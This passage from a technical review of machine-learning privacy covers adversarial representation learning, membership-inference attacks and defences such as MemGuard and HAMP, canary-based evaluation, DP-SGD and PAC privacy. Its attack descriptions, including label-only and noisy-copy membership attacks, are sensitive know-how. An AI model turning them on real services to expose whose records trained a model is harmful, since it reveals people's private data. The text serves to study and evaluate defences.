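The translator only puts the information left in the representation into a form that is easier to learn from. It can't add information about the photograph, which it never receives. The representation therefore already contained enough to identify 19.7% of the scenes when the direct attack identified 12.6%, and a better attack might identify more.

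The penalty on mutual information did much better here. Knowing whether a scene is indoors rules out roughly half of the possible types, so any useful representation should let an adversary do nearly twice as well as chance. The adversary's accuracy of 2.3% is about that level. But the method was not reliable. In another test, the server had to recognise people's faces, and the secret was whether two faces came from the same photograph. The penalty cut recognition accuracy from 77% to 30%, and the adversary still guessed the secret correctly 82% of the time, compared with 69% by chance.

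Stronger censoring did not solve the problem either. With a simulated adversary, increasing the censoring weight hurt performance on the main task for two datasets, with little or no gain in privacy, and made the secret easier to infer for two others. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary may have dominated the training, making the censoring counterproductive.

They also found leaks that training against a simulated adversary could not have stopped. They trained networks to tell men from women using faces of only one race, then used the networks' representations of new faces to guess which of four races each person belonged to. The guesses were right about 61% of the time, compared with 62% for a network trained on all four races and 43% by chance. Censoring an attribute requires training examples in which it varies, so a company whose photographs all show people of one race cannot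 censor race, even though its network still learns features that reveal it.

The attribute can also leak through explanations that a service may publish with its predictions, showing how much each input counted towards them. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on such explanations, describes an experiment by Duddu and Boutet in which the designer removed race or sex from both the training data and the inputs. The explanations still revealed the attribute, because other inputs act as proxies for it, and they revealed it better than the predictions alone did. A defence that censors only the predictions would not prevent this leak.

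Some vendors claim instead that nobody can reconstruct the original data. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, argues that a learned encoding can be impossible to invert, and reports one that reduces an image of a handwritten digit to two numbers, from which a model identifies the digit 98.6% of the time. Preventing reconstruction doesn't protect attributes. Reducing a day of smart-meter readings to "home" or "away" makes the readings impossible to recover, but a burglar could still learn whether the house was empty.

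### A guarantee against the ideal adversary

In reply to such attacks, a defender of adversarial training can say that the fault lies in how well the networks were trained and not in the objective. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove what the objective would achieve if the networks could represent any function and training found the optimum. Let H be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a yes-or-no secret after the release. Every adversary who has no other information about the secret must then be wrong with a probability of at least

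H / (2 · log₂(6/H)).

The bound covers adversaries of any design and any computing power, but it is loose. If the secret is a fair coin flip and the release reveals nothing about it, H is 1 bit and the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 19%, although every adversary would be wrong half the time.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure H for a real network. Zhao, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach the optimum, and they replace H with the log-loss of the best adversary they found. That loss is never below H but can be far above it, so the calculated guarantee may be too strong. In the earlier example of a report with two entries, where someone is home exactly when the entries differ, an adversary limited to weighted sums has a loss of 1 bit. Using that loss in the formula gives a guarantee that every adversary will be wrong at least 19% of the time,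 yet an adversary that compares the two entries is never wrong.

Their other main result doesn't depend on how well anyone trains a network. It gives a minimum cost for hiding an attribute that is related to what the recipient wants to predict. Suppose a retailer wants to know who will buy a product, and customers want to hide whether they are over 40. Let J be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the buying patterns of the two age groups, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. Let a be the adversary's advantage: the share of older customers whom the best adversary labels "over 40" minus the share of younger customers whom it labels that way. If a is at most J, the retailer's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least

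½ · (√J − √a)².

Predictions made from the released data can differ between the groups only as much as the data do. If the data look alike for both groups but the groups behave differently, the predictions must be wrong for some people in at least one group.

If 80% of older customers and 20% of younger ones buy the product, J is 0.28. Hiding age completely sets a to zero, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.14. The actual minimum is 0.6. A retailer who knows nothing about age has to predict "will buy" equally often in both groups. If the retailer predicts it for half of each group, at least 30% of the predictions are wrong in each, and no other share gives a lower total. If both groups bought at the same rate, J would be zero and the theorem would not imply any loss of accuracy.

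This limit applies to any method of hiding the attribute. In experiments on census records and photographs of faces, Zhao, Tian and colleagues found that adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and hiding the attribute than two differentially private methods, which either lost much more accuracy or left the attribute exposed. The result is fair for this task, but an attribute that many people share is close to what differential privacy deliberately lets analysts learn.

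### Whether a record was used for training

A data holder can also keep the records and let others use only a model trained on them. The mechanism is then the training procedure together with any changes to the model's answers. The usual test is a membership inference attack, like those on ContextGAN's synthetic data. If the model diagnoses a disease and was trained on patients' records, learning that a person's record was in the training data can reveal their health.

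Models leak whether a record was in their training data because they tend to fit that data too closely. For each query, a model typically returns a confidence score for every possible label, such as 97% "flu" and 3% "cold". It is often more confident and more accurate on records it trained on.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, applied the same contest as in GAP to this problem. A simulated adversary sees a record, its true label and the model's confidence scores, and guesses whether the record was in the training data. The model is trained to minimise

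prediction loss + λ · (the adversary's gain),

where λ sets how much privacy counts. The adversary compares the training records with a separate reference set.

Nasr and colleagues' argument for their method over differential privacy is context-aware: the method has to protect only the dataset that the data holder actually has. The adversary's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.6% on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, and from 63% to 51% on hospital records from Texas. The model lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy in each case. They wrote that no adversary could design a better attack than the one the defender had already anticipated.

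*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to a trained model's confidence scores without changing the model itself. The noise never changes which label has the highest score, so users get the same diagnosis as before. To choose the noise, the defender trains its own classifier to detect whether a record was in the training data, then searches for a small change to the scores that makes this classifier assign a 50% probability to membership. The defender applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget. The defence relies on the fact that noise which fools one classifier often fools another.

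Both defences looked almost perfect until other researchers changed the attack. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, used attacks that need no neural network. One of them guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence in the true label exceeds a threshold set separately for each label. Against adversarial regularisation, their attacks were right 59.5% of the time on the shopping records and 58.6% on the hospital records, compared with the 51.6% and 51.0% that Nasr and colleagues had reported. Against MemGuard, attack accuracy on the hospital records rose from 50.3% to 74.2%. They also found that adversarial regularisation protected no better than early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its records too closely.

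Song and Mittal's attacks use only information that the simulated adversary also had, so that adversary had failed to find the best use of it. Other attacks use information it was not given. The attacks in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) ignore the confidence scores. The simplest, called the gap attack, guesses "member" if the model labels a record correctly and "non-member" otherwise. If the model is right about 100% of its training records and 60% of others, the attack is right 70% of the time when members and non-members are equally common. MemGuard can't prevent this attack because it never changes the model's predicted labels.

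A stronger attack runs the model on thousands of copies of the record, each with random noise added, and counts how often the predicted label is correct. The model tends to keep labelling training records correctly under more noise than other records. The table shows the accuracy of each attack.

| Dataset | Confidence scores, no defence | Confidence scores, MemGuard | Gap attack, MemGuard | Noisy copies, MemGuard |
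|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 84.0% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Shopping | 86.1% | 50.0% | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 92.6% | 50.0% | 72.1% | 89.2% |
| Census | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The 50.0% in the third column should have raised suspicion, because the scores still show which label is highest, and an adversary who uses that label can do at least as well as the gap attack. If an attack does worse, the defence has disrupted that attack, and its failure is little evidence of how much information remains in the scores.

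Attacks that use noisy copies of a record take up to 10,000 queries per record, but limiting queries may not help much. Choquette-Choo and colleagues beat the gap attack by 4 percentage points with fewer than 100 queries, and *OSLO* (2024) proposes an attack that needs only one.

### Differentially private training

Designers who want a guarantee against every membership attack usually train with DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, calculates the change to the model's parameters that would reduce the loss on each record, and applies the average change. DP-SGD first shortens any record's change that exceeds a fixed length. This limits the sensitivity of the total to any one record, so adding Gaussian noise can hide that record's contribution. Composition over all the steps gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for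 the finished model. Post-processing preserves the guarantee, so it also covers every answer the model gives.

At ε around 1, the noise in DP-SGD often makes the model much less accurate, which is why designers turn to heuristic defences, which have no proof of privacy. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests, DP-SGD matched the accuracy of undefended models only with ε above 100. It did better when the model had already learned general features from public data.

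Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, asked whether newer heuristic defences offer a better bargain. They tested five on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes:

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the model from fitting its training records too closely by keeping its loss above a threshold.
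- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model learns each record's label only from models that never saw that record.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic pictures, which it labels using a model trained on the real ones.
- Self-supervised learning learns features from unlabelled pictures and uses the labels only for a last, simple step. Its inventors did not design it for privacy, but researchers have studied how much it leaks.

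### Why averages hide the most exposed people

Researchers usually report an attack's success over a whole dataset. A common measure is the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, which is the share of training records the attack correctly identifies when it mislabels only one in 1,000 other records as training records. An attack that guessed at random would score 0.1%.

Aerni and colleagues show that an attack's average score can hide one person's complete loss of privacy. They use a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes only whether one particular person was in the training data. That person has no privacy, but in a test with 25,000 training records, identifying them adds only 0.004 percentage points to the attack's score. Adding more people to the test makes the defence look even better.

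Real models show the same pattern. One study used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure how often an attack identified each picture. The true positive rate was about 4% over the whole dataset, but 99.9% for the most exposed picture. The pictures most at risk were unusual or wrongly labelled, such as a boat on land or people labelled "truck". A model can't work out such labels from other examples, so it has to memorise them.

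Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 test records, known as canaries, that imitate the most exposed records. They trained 64 models per defence, with each canary in half of them, and attacked each model using the other 63 for comparison. For each canary, they guessed whether the target model had trained on it by checking whether the model behaved more like those that had or those that hadn't. This gave 32,000 guesses, enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

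The canaries have to suit the defence. Randomly mislabelled pictures work well against most of the methods, but self-supervised learning mostly ignores labels, so Aerni and colleagues tested it with pictures from a different collection. SELENA's designers had proved that its ensemble of models leaks nothing about a record when an adversary asks only about that record. But if the data also contains a near-copy of a mislabelled record, models trained on the record pass its wrong label on through the copy. Aerni and colleagues found such near-copies in CIFAR-10, and for SELENA they used mislabelled pictures that had near-copies as canaries.

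They also adapted the attacks. Against HAMP, they used only the predicted labels. Against self-supervised learning, they measured how similar the network's features were for two altered copies of a picture, because the training rewards that similarity. This attack needs access to the network's internal features, which not every adversary would have.

The table gives the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, first for the standard attack on ordinary pictures and then for the adapted attack on canaries. Self-supervised learning has two rows, one for each version tested.

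| Method | Accuracy of the model | Ordinary pictures | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 88% | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
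| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, pushed further | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Data-free distillation appears to be the best heuristic defence when tested on ordinary pictures, but it is the second worst when tested on canaries. Some researchers had thought it was private because its synthetic pictures don't resemble the real ones. At 88% accuracy, the best heuristic defence, HAMP, still exposed canaries ten times as often as DP-SGD.

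DP-SGD performed best in this comparison, but without a meaningful privacy guarantee. Its ε was above 3,000 when tuned for 88% accuracy and above 100 million when tuned for 91%. At these values, the formal bound of e^ε puts no practical limit on what an adversary can learn. The formal analysis covers worst-case data and an adversary who watches every training step. An adversary who sees only the finished model, trained on ordinary pictures, seems to learn far less. Nobody has proved this, so at these settings DP-SGD is also a heuristic defence, and its protection depends on how typical the data and the adversary are. Aerni and colleagues knew of no adapted attack on DP-SGD that beats the standard one, but someone may find one.

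Its advantage also disappears at the top of its accuracy range. Gaining the last 0.7 percentage points raised the exposure of canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%, and SELENA was then both more accurate and more private. This may be partly because a model can recognise rare kinds of picture only by memorising rare examples, as the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has argued. The experiment used one dataset of small pictures, so the ranking could differ for medical records or text.

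### What a sound evaluation requires

The tester should freeze the defence and then attack it on held-out data, with adversaries that were not used in its training. These adversaries should train until their success stops rising. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) reports an adversary's success over its training time and compares it with the ideal adversary's success. The ideal adversary's success is known only for artificial data, such as Huang and colleagues' Gaussian mixture, which is a good reason to include such data in the tests.

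The adversary should also know how the defence works and adapt to it. Researchers studying model inversion, where an adversary tries to reconstruct training pictures from a model, have repeated the mistake made with MemGuard. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), defences changed the signals the attacks follow, but testers kept the same attacks and settings and judged the reconstructed pictures with a single image-recognition network. The paper concludes that "apparent privacy can reflect failure of the evaluation procedure".

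An attack's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *SoK* recommends comparing attribute inference with always guessing the most common value and with what can be inferred from related attributes. For membership inference, the gap attack can serve as the baseline.

Tests of hidden attributes mostly report averages, which can hide as much as they do in tests of membership. The 56% accuracy that Elazar and Goldberg measured could mean that every tweet weakly indicates its author's race, or that 12% of tweets reveal it with certainty and the rest reveal nothing, since 12% plus half of 88% is 56%. The second case is much worse for the people who wrote those 12%. A tester can tell the two cases apart by checking the adversary's accuracy on its most confident predictions, or by planting canaries.

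A new defence should also be compared with DP-SGD tuned to the same accuracy, and with alternatives that take little compute, such as early stopping. None of the original evaluations of the five defences on CIFAR-10 included a version of DP-SGD with more than 80% accuracy, so they compared accurate heuristic defences with a differentially private model that few people would want to use.

Even a careful test gives only a lower limit on leakage, because a better attack may exist, so an upper limit needs a proof. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a provable limit for models that make predictions about a person from their data. It uses certified robustness, a guarantee that the prediction stays the same if the input changes by less than a set amount. An adversary who sees only the prediction, and knows everything about the person except their exact age, then can't rule out any age that differs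 from the true one by less than that amount. Some of these ages may still be much more likely than others.

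## Noise fitted to how much a computation varies

A curator must work out a result's sensitivity before setting the noise for differential privacy. Nobody knows how to do this tightly for a neural network's predictions. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) replaces this analysis with measurement. The curator runs the computation on many versions of the data, measures how much the results vary, and adds enough noise to mask the variation. The proof covers every adversary, and the curator doesn't have to analyze how the computation works.

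### A guessing game

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory, which studies when a learner can succeed. Xiao and Devadas treat the adversary as a learner and ask when it must fail. Their definition describes a game:

1. The curator draws a dataset S from a distribution P.
2. The curator runs the mechanism M and publishes M(S).
3. The adversary, who knows P and M but not S, makes a guess about S.
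4. A rule ρ, fixed in advance, decides whether the guess is good enough.

The mechanism is PAC private for that P and ρ if no adversary can win with probability above 1 − δ. The rule for winning might require the adversary to reconstruct a photograph to within a set error, or to say correctly whether Alice's record is in S.

Curators rarely know the distribution their data came from, but they can create one. They take the records they hold, called the pool, and include each in S with probability 1/2. The adversary may know every record in the pool but does not know which ones are in S. Without seeing the output, the adversary has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether Alice is in S.

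Let p₀ be the adversary's best success rate without the output, and p their success rate with it. Xiao and Devadas measure the difference, which they call the posterior advantage, by a quantity that the mutual information between the dataset and the output limits:

p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(S; M(S)).

The inequality holds because the adversary computes the guess from the output, so the guess can't contain more information about S than the output does. A curator who keeps the mutual information below a budget B therefore limits how much information any guess can contain about S.

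For a membership guess, p₀ is 50%. A budget of 0.25 nats then limits p to 83.8%, and a budget of 2^−10 nats, about 0.001, limits it to 52.2%. For small budgets, the excess over 50% is about √(B/2), so halving the excess requires cutting the budget to a quarter. At 0.69 nats (ln 2) or more, the inequality sets no limit on membership guesses, but it can still limit harder ones. For example, if the adversary must identify one of 100 equally likely values, a budget of 1 nat keeps their success rate below about 36%.

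### From variation to noise

Suppose that the computation returns a single number and always gives the same result for the same data. The curator runs it on many subsets drawn from P and calculates the variance of the results. Adding Gaussian noise with variance

Var(M(S)) / (2B)

keeps the mutual information within the budget B.

If the computation returns several numbers, the curator calculates their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how they vary together. From this matrix, the curator finds the directions in which the results vary without correlation, and the variance λᵢ in each. The noise in direction i then has variance

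σᵢ² = √λᵢ · (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d) / (2B).

For example, suppose the variances are 4 and 0.01 and the budget is 0.25. The square roots of the variances are 2 and 0.1, which add up to 2.1. The noise variances are 2 × 2.1/0.5 = 8.4 in the first direction and 0.1 × 2.1/0.5 = 0.42 in the second.

These amounts of noise stay within the budget because the mutual information is at most half the sum of the ratios λᵢ/σᵢ², and ½(4/8.4 + 0.01/0.42) = 0.25. Noise of equal variance in both directions would need a variance of 8.02 in each to meet the same limit, or 16.04 in total instead of 8.82. The reduction can be much larger when a result consists of thousands of numbers that mostly vary together.

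The amount of noise is the same whichever subset S the curator uses. The curator and an adversary who knows the pool can both calculate it before the curator draws S, so the adversary learns nothing about S from the amount of noise. This avoids the leak in the median example.

There are often too many possible subsets to try them all. Xiao and Devadas prove that the curator can then estimate the covariance from randomly chosen subsets and add a safety margin. With enough runs, the limit holds with any level of confidence the curator chooses, as long as the results can't exceed a known size.

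### Less noise than what?

Xiao and Devadas argue that measured noise is often far smaller than worst-case noise. A simple sum shows when this is true. Suppose the pool contains 100 people who each earn 50 (in thousands of dollars), and the curator publishes the total income of a random half. Each person adds 50²/4 = 625 to the variance of the total, making it 62,500. At a budget of 2^−10, the noise variance is 512 times that, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 5,660.

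Differential privacy with ε = 0.1 gives a similar limit on membership guesses, 52.5% instead of 52.2%. The Laplace noise it needs depends on the highest income that the curator has to allow for:

| Guarantee | Limit on membership guesses | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| PAC privacy, budget 2^−10 | 52.2% | 5,660 |
| Differential privacy, incomes up to 5,000 | 52.5% | 71,000 |
| Differential privacy, incomes up to 50 | 52.5% | 710 |

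PAC privacy needs about a thirteenth as much noise as differential privacy if differential privacy has to allow for an income of 5,000, which nobody in the pool has. But if the curator knows that no income exceeds 50, PAC privacy needs eight times as much noise as differential privacy. A curator who doesn't know this can still use the smaller amount of noise for differential privacy by counting every income above 50 as 50, but this understates the total if anyone earns more than that.

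PAC privacy's advantage over the looser Laplace noise also depends on the size of the pool and the incomes in it. If one of the 100 people earns 5,000, the PAC noise rises to about 57,000, close to the Laplace noise of 71,000. If everyone earns 50, the PAC noise grows with the square root of the number of people while the Laplace noise stays the same, so with more than about 16,000 people, PAC privacy needs more noise than the looser version of differential privacy.

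This is because the budget limits what the output reveals about the whole sample, while ε limits what it reveals about one person. In the example with 100 equal incomes, an adversary who sees the noisy total can guess one person's membership with only 50.2% accuracy, because the other 99 people's membership is uncertain too. The limit of 52.2% is higher because it must also hold for computations in which all the leaked information concerns one person.

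This difference also affects Xiao and Devadas' main comparison, in which they average a random subset of CIFAR-10's 60,000 small pictures, each included with probability 1/2. The average is a list of 3,072 numbers. At a budget of 1 nat, noise with an average length of 0.28 is enough for PAC privacy, while a worst-case analysis requires 17.7, 63 times as much.

But a budget of 1 nat limits the adversary's accuracy only on average over all 60,000 pictures, to about 50.3%, and sets no limit for a particular picture. The worst-case noise limits accuracy to 50.1% for every picture. If both methods have to limit accuracy to 52.2% for each picture, the result reverses, because the PAC noise rises to about 9 while Gaussian noise of about 0.9 is enough for differential privacy.

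PAC privacy therefore offers little benefit for sums and averages when the curator can cap each person's contribution tightly. It is more promising for computations whose sensitivity nobody can work out. Xiao and Devadas trained a small neural network with 24,790 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, then added noise to the trained parameters. Accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.5%, but the privacy budget was again 1 nat, which is too large to limit how well someone can guess about one person.

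### When each question depends on the last answer

A single release is rarely enough, and mutual information doesn't simply add up over several. For two outputs R₁ and R₂,

I(S; R₁, R₂) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁),

and the last term can be larger than I(S; R₂), the information in the second output by itself.

If the curator knows all the questions in advance, they can treat them as one computation with a longer result. Xiao and Devadas did this for hospital data on 100 patients, publishing average age and weight together with average blood pressure. Noise with an average length of 4.57 kept the total leakage within 1 nat. Handling the two releases separately, with half a nat allowed for each, required an average length of 7.32.

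Public users of a prediction service can choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Suppose there are 128 possible subsets, and earlier answers have narrowed them down to two. The adversary now asks a question whose answer is 1 for one of these two and 0 for the other 127 subsets. The variance of the answer over all 128 subsets is 0.008, so the curator adds little noise. But the variance over the two remaining subsets is 0.25, so the noise variance is 32 times too small.

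Drawing a new subset for every question would prevent this build-up, but it would defeat the purpose, because after ten questions 99.9% of people would have been in at least one subset. Earlier research suggested that the curator could instead add noise for the worst possible belief an adversary might hold, much as differential privacy does, or accept a limit on leakage that grows with the square of the number of questions.

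Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, found a better solution, in which the curator keeps track of what the adversary can have learned. The curator begins with equal probabilities for all the subsets and then, for each question:

1. runs the computation on every subset;
2. calculates the variance of the results using the current probabilities;
3. adds the noise that this variance requires for a budget b, and publishes the answer for the secret subset;
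4. updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, raising those of subsets whose results lie close to the published answer.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the curator's probabilities always match those of an ideal adversary who has seen the same answers. Each answer therefore adds at most b to the total leakage, so T answers leak at most bT, however the adversary chooses the questions. This holds as long as the adversary learns about the secret subset only from the answers.

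### Private predictions

Zhu and colleagues used this to build a prediction service. They made 128 subsets of the training data, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trained a model on each subset. One of the models is secretly designated the real one. For every question, the service runs all 128 models, adds noise to the real model's answer and returns the class with the highest score.

The service uses only each model's predicted label, because models trained on different subsets usually agree on the label but not on their exact confidence. With the smallest budget tested, 2^−32 per question, adding noise to confidence scores gave 33% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while adding it to labels gave 88%.

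The table shows average accuracy on six datasets, with the last column at that same budget.

| Dataset | One model trained on all data | Trained on half, no noise | Trained on half, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (2 classes) | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| Bank marketing (2) | 92.0% | 91.7% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures (10) | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures (100) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 56.1% |
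| Film reviews (2) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| News articles (4) | 91.6% | 90.4% | 79.3% |

At this budget, the service can answer a million questions, and membership guesses will still be correct at most 51.08% of the time. Differential privacy gives the same limit at ε = 0.04.

Accuracy hardly changes when the budget per question falls from 2^−16 to 2^−32. Zhu and colleagues explain this by the stability of the predictions. Under their noise formula, if all 128 models agree, the variance is zero and the service adds no noise. If a single model disagrees, the noise at 2^−32 is about 4,000 times the difference between the two answers, so the service in effect picks between them at random. The accuracy of 69.1% on film reviews is about what would result if the models were unanimous on four reviews in ten and the service picked at random for the rest.

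This behaviour protects the people whom heuristic defences expose most. When a picture has a wrong label, the 64 models trained on it may repeat the label while the other 64 give the right answer. The two groups then disagree as much as possible, so the noise is also largest. The limit of 51.08% applies to every record, including unusual ones.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked the service with an adversary who knows all 128 subsets and models, asks about pictures from the pool, and draws the best possible conclusion from the answers. After a million questions at 2^−32, the adversary guessed right 49.85% of the time, no better than chance. At 2^−16, it guessed right 64.9% of the time, and at 2^−12 it identified every record after 600,000 questions. Better-chosen questions might reveal more, but the proven limit would still apply.

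The usual way to make predictions differentially private is to train models on separate parts of the data and publish a noisy majority vote. Zhu and colleagues limited the success rate of membership guesses to 73.1%, which corresponds to ε = 1, for both this method and their own. As the number of questions grew, the voting method's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it has to allow for one record changing a vote on every question.

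Training a CIFAR-10 model from scratch with differential privacy at ε = 1 has reached 72.3% accuracy. The PAC-private service is 87.79% accurate and can answer about 477 million queries before its limit rises to 73.1%. This is a gain for a company that only wants to serve predictions, but the owner of a differentially private model can publish it and let anyone query it any number of times.

A PAC-private service can also be used to train a publishable model if suitable public data are available. Zhu and colleagues had the service label 210,000 public pictures of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10, then trained a new model on the labelled pictures. Anyone can use that model without further leakage, because training on the service's answers is post-processing.

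Only 59% of the labels were right, because the public pictures differed from the private ones. But the curator knows how the noise is distributed and can keep only the labels that the noise is very unlikely to have changed. This left about 84,000 pictures, more than 95% of them correctly labelled. The new model was 91.86% accurate, better than the service that labelled its training pictures, and membership guesses could be right at most 50.49% of the time. Differentially private training that starts from a model trained on public pictures has reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1, which limits correct membership guesses to 73.1%.

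### A database that runs each query once

An earlier database system called PAC-DB ran every computation 128 times, which takes a lot of computing. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets equivalent answers from a single run. It uses 64 subsets of customers and gives each customer a scrambled 64-digit binary code with exactly 32 ones. Each digit indicates whether the customer is in the corresponding subset. As the database reads a customer's record, it adds the value to the running total of each subset whose digit is 1. At the end, it picks one of the 64 totals at random, doubles it because each subset holds half the customers, and adds noise based on how much the totals vary.

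Queries take about twice as long as they do without privacy. In a test with thousands of varied queries, the median query took 2.54 times as long, and more than 90% took less than ten times as long. At a budget of 1/128 per published number, the median error was 3.2% on a standard set of business queries and 3.7% on a set of web traffic queries.

Battiston and colleagues write that this budget limits the accuracy of membership guesses to 53%, but the formula they cite gives 56% for a single number and about 70% for a query that returns ten numbers. The system draws new subsets for every query and counts the budget per query, so nothing limits the leakage over a whole session. An analyst who repeats a query 100 times and averages the answers can reduce an error of 3% to about 0.3%.

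The system can't yet handle many queries. Of 15,301 test queries, it privatised and ran 35%. It ran another 15% unchanged because they didn't touch protected data, and correctly refused 7% that would have released protected columns. Most of the rest used features it doesn't support, such as window functions, which compare each row with its neighbours. In the web traffic set, it rejected 17 of 43 queries.

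### Noise that isn't Gaussian

The noise formula can add more noise than the budget requires because it depends only on the variance of the results. Suppose a computation returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. It can't reveal more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a budget of 0.69 requires no noise. The formula still gives a noise variance of 0.18, and someone who rounds the published number to 0 or 1 will be wrong 12% of the time.

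In *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) prove that the underlying limit on mutual information is exact only when the noisy output follows a Gaussian distribution. For any other output, the true leakage is below the limit, so some of the noise is unnecessary. Two mechanisms with the same budget can therefore leak different amounts, and one with a larger budget can leak less than one with a smaller budget.

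One of their remedies is to keep the Gaussian noise, estimate how far the output is from Gaussian, and subtract the difference from the recorded leakage. This leaves more of the budget for later answers, though it doesn't make the current one more accurate.

Their other remedy, Residual-PAC privacy, measures the uncertainty about the data that remains after the release. The designer sets a minimum for this uncertainty and looks for the smallest noise, of any shape, that meets it. The search resembles the training in generative adversarial privacy. One network is trained to produce the noise and another is trained to reconstruct the data from the noisy output. The second network's log-loss estimates the remaining uncertainty.

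Zhang and Vorobeychik tested this method on three image datasets and one dataset of news articles. It needed less noise than the Gaussian formula at the same budget and kept the predictions more accurate. They prove that it finds the best noise if the second network is ideal. As with other simulated adversaries, a real network's log-loss can be higher than the true remaining uncertainty, and the release then leaks more than the designer intended. The Gaussian formula's limit doesn't depend on how well anyone trains a network.

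### What the limit takes for granted

Critics of context-aware guarantees usually object that the assumed distribution may be wrong. Xiao and Devadas concede that PAC privacy doesn't apply if the curator can't simulate how the data arise. But they reply that a curator who samples from a pool creates the distribution and so knows it exactly. Sampling reduces accuracy because the computation uses only half of the records. On CIFAR-100, this alone reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 77.8%.

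Sampling also changes what the guarantee protects. The secret is now which records the curator used, and the proof treats the records themselves as known. Suppose a ward has four patients who all have the same disease, and the hospital publishes the proportion who are ill. The proportion is 100% for every subset, so its variance is zero and the hospital adds no noise. An adversary who already knew all four patients' records learns nothing, but a neighbour who knew only that Bob was on the ward learns that he is ill. Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 would add noise of scale 10 to a count of ill patients, which would conceal this.

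The adversary must also have no other source of information about the sample. With 128 subsets, learning whether one person is in the sample rules out about half of the remaining subsets. An adversary who knows the subsets and the membership of about ten people could usually identify the secret subset, and so learn everyone else's membership. Zhu and colleagues point out that a realistic adversary wouldn't know the subsets, and a curator has no reason to tell people whether their records were used. Differential privacy needs neither condition, because its guarantee holds even if the adversary knows every other record.

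The budget limits only the average leakage, so a rare output can still reveal a great deal, as with the 20-bit codes. Suppose every subset of the pool is possible and the computation returns 1 if 20 particular people are all in the sample, and 0 otherwise. The answer is 1 about once in a million draws, so its variance is tiny. At a budget of 2^−10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. A published number close to 1 therefore reveals that all 20 were included.

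According to Zhu and colleagues, one advantage of PAC privacy is that it limits guesses about a group more tightly than guesses about one person, since a group's membership is harder to guess to begin with. The limit on the success rate is indeed tighter for a group, but differential privacy can make it tighter still. Before the release, an adversary has about a one in a million chance of correctly guessing the membership of all 20 people. PAC privacy with a budget of 2^−10 allows the release to multiply that chance by up to 230, while differential privacy with ε = 0.1 allows a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

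The remaining drawback is the amount of computation. Zhu and colleagues had to train 128 models and run all of them for every question. In the image tests, each model had 36.5 million parameters. They argue that training happens only once and that the models can run in parallel, so users wait hardly any longer. For a model that takes months to train, 128 copies would be impractical. With fewer subsets, each record could still appear in half of them, but the secret subset would be easier to identify. If there were eight, an adversary who knew what each contained could usually identify the secret one by learning whether each of about six people was in it.

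## Rewriting text with language models to hide personal attributes

PAC privacy needs many versions of the data, but someone who wants to post a comment online has only one, and adding Gaussian noise to its words would make no sense. The other methods need a data distribution and a distortion measure, and text has no agreed version of either. Nobody can say how probable each possible comment is. Counting changed words doesn't measure distortion well, because deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. *Tau-Eval* (2025) compares anonymisers on a range of tasks. Anonymised film reviews still showed whether the reviewer liked the film, but performance on medical reasoning fell sharply, and no single measure consistently tracked the loss.

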